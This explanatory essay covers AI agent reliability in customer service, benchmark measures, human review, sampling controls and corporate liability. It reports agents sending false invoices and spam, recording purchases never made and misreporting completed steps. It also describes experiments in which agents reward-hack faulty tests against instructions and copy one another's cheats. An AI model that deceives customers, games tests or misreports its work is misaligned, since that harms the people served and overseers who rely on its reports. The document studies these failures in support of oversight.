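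An earlier trial went worse for outsiders. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each received $300, a computer and the directive to "make as much money as possible". Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them spam. The agents earned nothing, and Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. An invoice alone does not create a debt, but a company whose agent sent false invoices could face claims from people who paid and penalties for deceiving them.

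### A simulated customer and a written policy

Researchers can count failures with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) is a well-known one for customer service. It gives the agent a written company policy, a database of customers and orders, and tools for reading and changing the data. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

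Suppose the simulated customer wants to exchange a blue kettle for a red one, or get a refund if no red kettle is in stock. The policy allows only one correct result. After the conversation, a program compares the database with that result. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the program also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. The agent fails if it refunds the kettle when it should have exchanged it, even if it was polite.

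The original benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Its successor, described by Barres and colleagues in *τ²-Bench* (2025), tells the agent to "be helpful and always follow the policy", which can conflict when a customer wants something the policy forbids. It also adds technical support tasks for a telecoms company, in which the customer can also act, for example by changing a phone setting. *MUA-RL* (2025) counts 114 of these telecoms tasks.

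Scores have risen quickly. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks in the original benchmark. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 92% of the retail tasks and 99% of the telecoms tasks in its successor. The benchmarks differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large for those differences to explain. Stronger models have come out since.

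*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists several ways an agent can fail, including giving wrong information, violating a policy, misunderstanding the customer and not completing a transaction. An 8% failure rate therefore does not mean that the agent broke the rules in 8% of conversations. Only some of these failures would cost the company money or commit it to anything.

An agent can also pass after breaking a rule. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires. The agent passes because the database ends up correct.

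This is a serious weakness for measuring promises. In the espresso machine case, the agent should refuse the late return and leave the database unchanged. If it promises a refund but doesn't record it, the database also stays unchanged, so the agent could pass unless the test checks its messages for the promise. Air Canada's chatbot, which only gave Jake Moffatt information, might have passed for the same reason.

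### Eight conversations in a row

A company answers for every conversation its agent has. If each conversation succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *k* conversations all succeed is *pᵏ*. At a 90% success rate, the chance that eight conversations all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

| Success rate per conversation | All 8 succeed | All 50 succeed | All 100 succeed |
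|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.5% | less than 0.01% |
| 98% | 85% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 92% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

To have an even chance of getting through 1,000 conversations without an error, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.93%.

Researchers report two measures with similar names. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts, while pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) uses both, for one to four attempts. If an agent has a 90% success rate and its attempts are independent, its pass^4 is 66% and its pass@4 is 99.99%. Pass@k may matter more to a programmer who can run an agent four times and keep the best result, but pass^k is more relevant to a retailer, which can't take back bad promises because a later conversation went well.

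The formula fails when conversations are not independent. Suppose there are ten equally common questions, and the agent always answers nine correctly and one wrongly. If eight customers each pick a question at random, there is still a 43% chance that all get the right answer. If all eight ask the same randomly chosen question, perhaps because of a product recall, there is a 90% chance that they all get the right answer and a 10% chance that none does. The average number of errors is 0.8 in both cases.

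Repeating the same benchmark task can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it is. If an agent always passes half of the tasks and passes the other half 80% of the time, its average is 90%. Averaged over all the tasks, it would pass the same task eight times in a row about 58% of the time. But if eight customers each brought a randomly chosen task, it would have only a 43% chance of serving them all correctly.

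A faulty update or a trick posted online can also make many conversations fail at once. A busy day can do the same if one agent has to keep track of everything, and a test that runs one conversation at a time would miss that. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy things for a conference. The agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods barely arrived in time. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

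### An average can hide the worst tasks

An agent's reliability can also vary greatly within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That was twice the share in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the rate was 79% for checking on training runs, in which a model learns from data, but that agents failed 75% of the time at writing code for inference, which means running a finished model.

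If tasks succeed or fail independently, a manager who used the 46% average would expect three in a row to succeed about 10% of the time. The chance is actually 49% for three training-run checks and less than 2% for three inference coding tasks.

These figures come from research at an AI company, where failed tasks mostly waste time and computing power, so they don't predict how often an agent will mistreat customers. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and the rate might fall if they gave their agents every task. But the same problem can arise at our retailer. Suppose 4,500 of its 5,000 weekly chats are about delivery dates and contain 20 mistakes, while the other 500 are about late returns and contain 80. The agent is right 98% of the time overall, but it gets 16% of late returns wrong. The retailer could prevent most of the mistakes by requiring human approval for late returns,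 which are only a tenth of its chats.

### Hostile customers and rare cases

*Lost in Simulation* argues that language models are unreliable substitutes for human customers in these tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures how human and simulated customers behave differently on the 165 original tasks, including how they communicate and react. A simulated customer who states her order number clearly and stays calm may be easier to serve than a person who is angry about a broken machine.

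Standard tasks also give the customer a goal with one correct outcome, whereas a hostile customer invents facts and keeps looking for a weakness. Anthropic's employees convinced Claudius, without showing any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for its manager, but the newer agent rejected the Fortune journalists' forged letter on hotel letterhead. That is encouraging, but attackers can try many times. If a trick works on average once in 200 attempts, and the attempts are independent, somebody who opens 200 chats has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

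Rare cases are a problem even without an attacker. A situation that comes up once in every 1,000 conversations would have about a 15% chance of appearing in a random sample of 165. Our retailer would see it about five times a week. If the agent lost $10,000 each time, the five errors would cost $50,000, more than the $40,000 it loses on a hundred ordinary refunds. A benchmark that weights every task equally would hardly reflect that difference.

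### Would people do better?

Employees also break rules, and some give discounts to anyone who complains loudly enough. Petersson told Fortune that he doesn't think humans could do much better than the vending machine agent, but he gave no error rates, and his company promotes the idea of businesses run by AI. He was more critical of Luna, saying that a human boss would probably have dismissed the late worker much sooner. In Andon Labs' latest trial, Fable turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical site run by people, according to Faisal. Those figures measure sales rather than mistakes, and new websites would probably do worse than established ones whoever ran them.

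A fair comparison would give trained clerks and AI agents the same customers, policy and tools, and measure both the number and the cost of their errors. If clerks made 60 wrong refunds in 5,000 chats and the agent made 100, the agent's errors would cost the retailer an extra $16,000 a week, which might still be less than the wages it saved. If the clerks made 120, the retailer would have fewer errors with the agent. The comparison might also help a judge decide whether using the agent was careless.

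### Failures that bind the company and failures that don't

The benchmarks do not test whether a company would have to honour its agent's mistake. Suppose an agent wrongly approves three refunds. The first customer asked an honest question and posted her machine back because of the answer. The second asked for $4,000 back on a $400 machine. The third falsely claimed her machine had arrived broken. A benchmark would count all three refunds as the same failure, but the retailer would probably have to pay only the first customer.

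A test could separate these cases by recording what the customer knew, what the company had told her the agent was allowed to do, and what she did because of its answer. Lawyers could then judge a sample of the failures, and the retailer could estimate how many of its hundred weekly mistakes it would have to pay for.

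## Human approval and other controls inside the firm

A retailer whose AI agent makes a hundred mistakes a week has to decide which ones an employee should try to catch, and whether to check for them before or after the customer gets an answer. Utah is testing a gradual approach with acne treatments.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults in Utah. A patient pays $4.99 a month, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. She can get a prescription in 10 to 15 minutes, according to *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026).

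Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, which includes up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews all of them afterwards, with reviews at least weekly. After that, physicians check only a sample. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a monthly sample of at least 10%, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample. To reach each new stage, Nolla needs the state's written approval, at least 95% agreement between its system and the physicians, and no serious adverse events.

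The first stage can stop a bad prescription before it does harm. A physician should notice a cream that conflicts with the patient's questionnaire, but cannot notice what the patient left out. The stage may last only four weeks, so it could end before a slow side effect appears. A hundred patients are also too few to reveal rare faults. A fault that affects one patient in a thousand has only about a 10% chance of occurring among them. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That would help with rare faults if someone checked those cases carefully.

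A system can also meet the 95% requirement by luck. If physicians would agree with it only 93% of the time in the long run, it would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95 agreements in its first 100 cases. Physicians can also agree with a wrong recommendation, especially if they see it before making up their own minds.

The second stage can reveal the same mistakes, but by then a patient may have used the wrong cream for a week. That delay is tolerable for mild acne treatments but would not be for a drug that can do permanent harm in a day. However, physicians see several times as many cases at this stage, so they have a better chance of seeing an unusual one.

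### What a sample can find

Once physicians check only a sample, they will never see many of the faults. Suppose the system makes a certain mistake in 1% of its prescriptions. The chance that 50 randomly chosen prescriptions are all free of it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the sample has only about a 39% chance of containing the mistake. In general, if a fault occurs in a share *p* of cases, a random sample of *n* contains it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

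| Cases checked | Fault in 5% of cases | Fault in 1% of cases | Fault in 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99% | 39% |

If Nolla issued 500 prescriptions a month, physicians would check 50 of them in a 10% sample. It would take them six months to check 300, and by then the fault would have affected about 30 patients.

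These figures also assume that the physician recognises the mistake when it comes up. If she recognises it only half the time, the chance of finding it in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to 78%.

A company can find more mistakes by checking the riskiest cases. If our retailer's agent gets 80 of 500 late returns wrong but only 20 of its 4,500 other refund chats, a random sample of 50 from all the refund chats has a 64% chance of containing a mistake. A random sample of 50 late returns is almost certain to contain one, and would probably contain about eight, enough to show a pattern.

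Utah has made a similar change to an older pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs, and physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Under that rule, Doctronic could have passed the first stage with hardly any renewals of some drugs. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before that group can advance. In April 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

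Complaints reveal some of the errors that samples miss. Nolla's physicians must review every case in which a patient reports a side effect. The retailer can expect to hear from customers whose refunds its agent wrongly refused, but hardly any customers will report a $400 refund they were not owed.

### Limits, fixed rules and approved wording

A company can prevent many mistakes, or at least cap their cost, without sending them to a reviewer. If the payment system rejects any refund above $500, no customer can talk the agent into sending $4,000. But that limit would not have stopped the $400 refund for the espresso machine, or a hundred others like it. For those, the retailer needs a second limit, on total refunds, perhaps one that halts automatic refunds when they reach twice the usual daily amount.

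Limits on authority guard against an agent taking the wrong kind of action. A refund agent does not need to change prices, read other customers' addresses or delete records, so its login should not let it do these things.

A fixed rule outside the model can catch errors when the model misinterprets an instruction, omits it or drops it after a customer argues. The retailer could write an ordinary program that blocks a refund if more than 30 days have passed since the purchase. Nolla's system has rules that block or hand off patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne is too severe, and it cannot order oral drugs at all. Such rules depend on accurate information. If a patient does not know that she is pregnant, the program will let her through.

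All these controls apply to the agent's actions, so they don't stop it from making a promise. With the date rule in place, the agent could still tell the customer that her $400 is on its way. The payment would then fail, and the retailer would owe her an explanation and quite possibly the money.

The retailer therefore also has to control what the agent says about refunds. One way is to have the agent find the right paragraph of the approved returns policy and show it word for word. This guards against invented policies like the one Cursor's support bot announced, but it does not help if the agent picks the wrong paragraph or the text is out of date. In Air Canada's case, a link to the correct rule did not make up for the chatbot's wrong answer. A safer design has the date program write the sentence that states the decision ("This order is 41 days old and is not eligible for a refund") and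 leaves the rest of the conversation to the model.

### Approval has to come before the promise

Human approval means a person must agree before an AI system's proposed action takes effect. Companies usually require it above a threshold, such as refunds over $300. This works for mistakes that are expensive but rare enough for someone to review each one. A threshold can also depend on the kind of case. For the retailer, requiring approval for any return after thirty days would be more useful than setting an amount, since a late refund of $40 is as much a mistake as one of $400.

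In a sense, the retailer in the espresso machine case already had human approval, because an employee in the returns department looked at the date and refused to pay. But the agent had promised the refund a week earlier, and the customer had already posted the machine. The employee's check delayed the payment but did not undo the promise. To prevent the commitment, the agent would have had to tell her, "A colleague will confirm this by tomorrow", and a colleague would have had to review the refund before it was final.

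Two-person review guards against a single reviewer's slip or dishonesty, and Amazon extended it after its outages. It works best if the second person decides without seeing the first one's judgment. Even then, two competent people may disagree. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics read the same 40 data analyses and judged whether each contained a major error, without knowing that AI agents had written them. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers have much less room to disagree about the date on a receipt, but they may still differ over a claim that a machine "arrived faulty".

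### Logs, shut-off and past cases

Logs help a firm find out what happened, but they don't prevent mistakes by themselves. A useful log for the retailer would record the conversation, the policy text the agent saw, the model version, each action the agent took and the name of anyone who approved it. With that record, the retailer can tell whether a run of bad refunds began with a new policy page or with the supplier's update.

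A shut-off can stop errors that are still happening. Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* suggests deciding before launch which actions require an emergency stop. The company also needs to be able to operate without the agent. If an employee takes ten minutes per refund chat, the retailer's 5,000 weekly chats would take 833 hours, the work of about 21 people. A manager without those people may leave a faulty agent running because having no one to answer customers seems worse.

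Stopping the agent does not help the people it has already misled. If a reviewer finds one wrong refusal in a random sample of 300 chats, and the agent has handled 50,000 similar chats, the best estimate is about 167 wrong refusals. The retailer can search its logs for the affected customers and pay them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority advises companies to act especially quickly when an agent deals with large numbers of people. In Utah, a company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to checking every prescription its system handles.

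### California's fifteen minutes

From January 1, 2027, a new California law will give customers of businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue the right to ask for a human (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep her total wait under an hour, and it may not pass its chatbot off as a human.

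A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, so twenty violations could cost a company up to $195,000. Customers cannot sue under the law. A company makes a good-faith effort if it follows commercially reasonable standards designed to comply with the law, so a long queue on one unusually busy day would not necessarily be a violation.

The rule addresses a customer stuck with a chatbot that keeps refusing or misunderstanding her. It would not have helped the customer with the espresso machine, who was happy with the agent's answer and had no reason to ask for anyone else. The law also does not require the person who picks up to have the power to fix anything. An employee who can only read out what the agent has already written would seem to satisfy it.

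CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed an earlier version of the bill in a letter, warning of significant operational and compliance costs. Software suppliers are adapting. For example, PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Its customers avoid paying twice for the same chat, but Zendesk earns more if its AI does not hand the chat over. Utah tries to avoid that incentive by writing its agreements so that a company gains nothing from passing fewer patients to a physician.

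### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Experts do worse when an AI gives them wrong advice. In a 2025 experiment, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose and showed them ChatGPT's recommendations. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in AI. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, while the others scored 85%.

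An earlier study of 27 radiologists, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, found a larger effect. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

Both experiments compared bad advice with good advice, so they don't show that the doctors would have done better alone. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments provides more direct evidence. It found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better, apparently because people overruled it at the wrong times. A company that adds a human reviewer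 to a very accurate agent could therefore end up with slightly worse decisions.

Agents that carry out long tasks give the reviewer more to read. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each, using an agent that works in a web browser and lists its steps. Participants in the first study worked at a large technology firm and knew such systems well. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes over four visits. The participant and the agent got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In another task, the participant believed the agent's report that it had added three items to a shopping cart, though the cart held only two.

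Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a clearer display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants often defended a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's reasonable-looking process. The study had twelve participants, too few to measure any of these effects precisely. Still, the results suggest that a company could be misled if it judges its review process by how quickly and confidently employees complete it.

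Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An employee who approves refunds from an agent that is right 98% of the time has a similar task, because only one refund in fifty is wrong.

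*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on faulty AI advice when the interface made them think before accepting it, though they liked that interface less. The retailer could apply this by hiding the agent's decision until the reviewer has entered the purchase date and her own answer. Airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice, and the retailer could test its reviewer in a similar way. If it plants 20 wrong refunds a month and she catches 14, she is probably catching about 70% of the real ones.

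None of this evidence comes from a refund desk. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all of them predate agents that work alone for long periods. The rate of planted errors is also often far higher than a good system's error rate. The experiments are good evidence that a human check misses many errors, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many a particular company's reviewers will miss.

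### Blame without control

An employee who must approve 400 refunds in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If checking a refund properly takes six minutes, she can check 80 and has to approve the other 320 unchecked. She may also have no way to pause the agent, and her manager may judge her by the length of the queue. When a bad refund is discovered, the log will still show that she approved it.

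The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a well-known example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so some of the blame was fair. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, and people are bad at watching a machine when they almost never have to step in.

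Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write of an "illusion of accountability" when a system lists its steps without really letting people check them. The illusion may not even protect the company. In England, a reviewer who carelessly approves a false statement could be the human wrongdoer required for a vicarious liability claim. A log showing that each approval took five seconds would then help the customer's lawyer argue that the reviewer was careless.

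Utah's pilot creates a milder version of the problem. Every prescription goes out under the licence of a physician, who is the prescriber of record. Once only a 10% sample is checked, that physician may answer for the other 90%, which nobody has read. The state also puts some of the burden on the company, which must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI's work or set aside its own money instead. The company's terms of use may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

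A reviewer has real control if she has enough time for each case, can see the facts behind the agent's proposal, and can reject it or stop the agent without asking anyone. If the retailer can't give her these conditions, it would be more honest to let the agent act alone within narrow limits and hold responsible the manager who set them.

### When AI agents check one another

Since people are slow and expensive, companies may want a second AI agent to check the first. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows one way this can go wrong. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid set programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could submit honest code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass the test.

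In the first experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of one another's work. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Nearly every cheat carried the label "rejected", but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still went on to cheat.

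The reviewer still kept out almost all the bad code, which is mainly what a company wants from it. But other agents were learning how to cheat from rejected attempts, so the reviewer had more cheats to catch, and a less accurate one would have let more through. For example, the retailer's refund agents might share case notes, and one of them might get a late return past the date rule by entering a false purchase date. If the others can still read those notes, marking the refund "reversed" may not stop them from copying the trick. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

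Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least when nothing had marked the cheat as accepted. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning 12 did, and after two warnings 2 did. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, but when a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had seen no cheat. The retailer could therefore replace bad cases in the shared notes with a warning and restart any agents that had read those cases.

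The choice of model mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The results don't show how often refund agents would start cheating on their own, because all the tasks were programming problems and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

An AI reviewer can also check too little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which one AI checked financial figures in drafts written by another. About 30% of the figures were wrong. When the researchers told the reviewer that only 3% were, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. A company that tells its AI reviewer how reliable the drafting AI is may weaken the check.

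### A named owner, a senior manager and the board

Someone inside the company has to decide on these controls. Deloitte, a consultancy, advises companies to settle before launch who owns the business process, what the agent may do alone and who can step in. The advice comes with no evidence that companies that follow it have fewer errors, but it addresses a real problem. At the retailer, the customer service manager may think the engineers chose the refund limit, while the engineers think they copied it from the manager's policy. A named owner has to know the limit and be able to explain it. She also needs the power to change it and a budget for review, or she becomes another crumple zone. Naming her does not ordinarily make her liable to the customer.

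Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it has to show that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position.

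A case without any AI shows how this could work. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. A manager whose bank licenses an AI agent could expect similar questions about its supplier. The supplier's statement that the agent is 98% accurate would be a weak answer if nobody at the bank had tested the agent on the bank's own customers.

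These rules do not cover an ordinary retailer. If it is incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, its directors have a duty of oversight under a line of cases beginning with *Caremark* in 1996. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if the directors made no effort to set up a system for reporting and controlling risks, or if they had one and consciously ignored the warnings it produced. The directors must have acted in bad faith, so a poor system alone does not make them liable.

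Such claims rarely succeed, but one survived an early challenge in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell had killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular reports on the subject and no schedule for discussing it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case continue because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a lower Delaware court held that senior officers also have a duty of oversight, generally within their own areas.

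Blycha and colleagues cite *Caremark* and *Marchand*, along with Australian and British law, to argue that directors ought to know about harm from AI agents that employees use without permission. That may be right under a negligence standard, but a shareholder in Delaware would have to show more than negligence. A board that never asked about an AI system setting every price in the shop would be at some risk, while one that received a quarterly report on errors per thousand chats would be fairly safe unless the figure rose from 20 to 200 and the directors knowingly did nothing. Any damages would go to the company, so the customer with the espresso machine would get nothing from such a case.

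### What review costs

Companies use AI agents largely to save employees' time, but reviewing the agents' work uses up some of the time saved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that reading the changed code, running the tests and comparing the result with the task takes far more work than clicking "approve", and that a company's capacity for this review does not grow when its agents produce more.

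If the retailer's employees used to need ten minutes for each refund chat, made no mistakes and cost $30 an hour, the agent saves $25,000 a week in wages, or about $20,400 after the supplier's fee. It also makes 100 wrong refunds of $400 each. A reviewer needs six minutes per chat, which costs $3, and catches three-quarters of the mistakes before the agent answers. The date rule in the last row is assumed to stop all 80 mistakes on late returns.

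| Control | Weekly cost of review | Weekly cost of remaining mistakes | Weekly gain from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40,000 | −$19,600 |
| Review of all 5,000 chats | $15,000 | $10,000 | −$4,600 |
| Review of the 500 late returns | $1,500 | $16,000 | $2,900 |
| Fixed date rule, no review | $0 | $8,000 | $12,400 |

Without any control, the agent costs more than it saves. Reviewing everything reduces the loss, but the retailer is still worse off than it was with employees. The date rule works best because it settles a simple question at almost no cost. It would help a company much less if its agent's mistakes were on questions of judgment, such as whether a customer broke the machine herself.

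Reviewing a case is worth the money if the chance of a mistake, multiplied by its cost and by the reviewer's chance of catching it, exceeds the cost of the review. For a late return without the date rule, that product is 0.16 × $400 × 0.75, or $48, and the review costs $3. For the other chats it is about $1.33, so the retailer should review only a sample of them. If a better model brought the error rate on late returns down to 1%, the review would break even, and it would lose money if the reviewer also became less alert. If the agent could place a $40,000 order by mistake, six minutes of an employee's time would be worth paying for even if the mistake happened only once in 5,000 orders.
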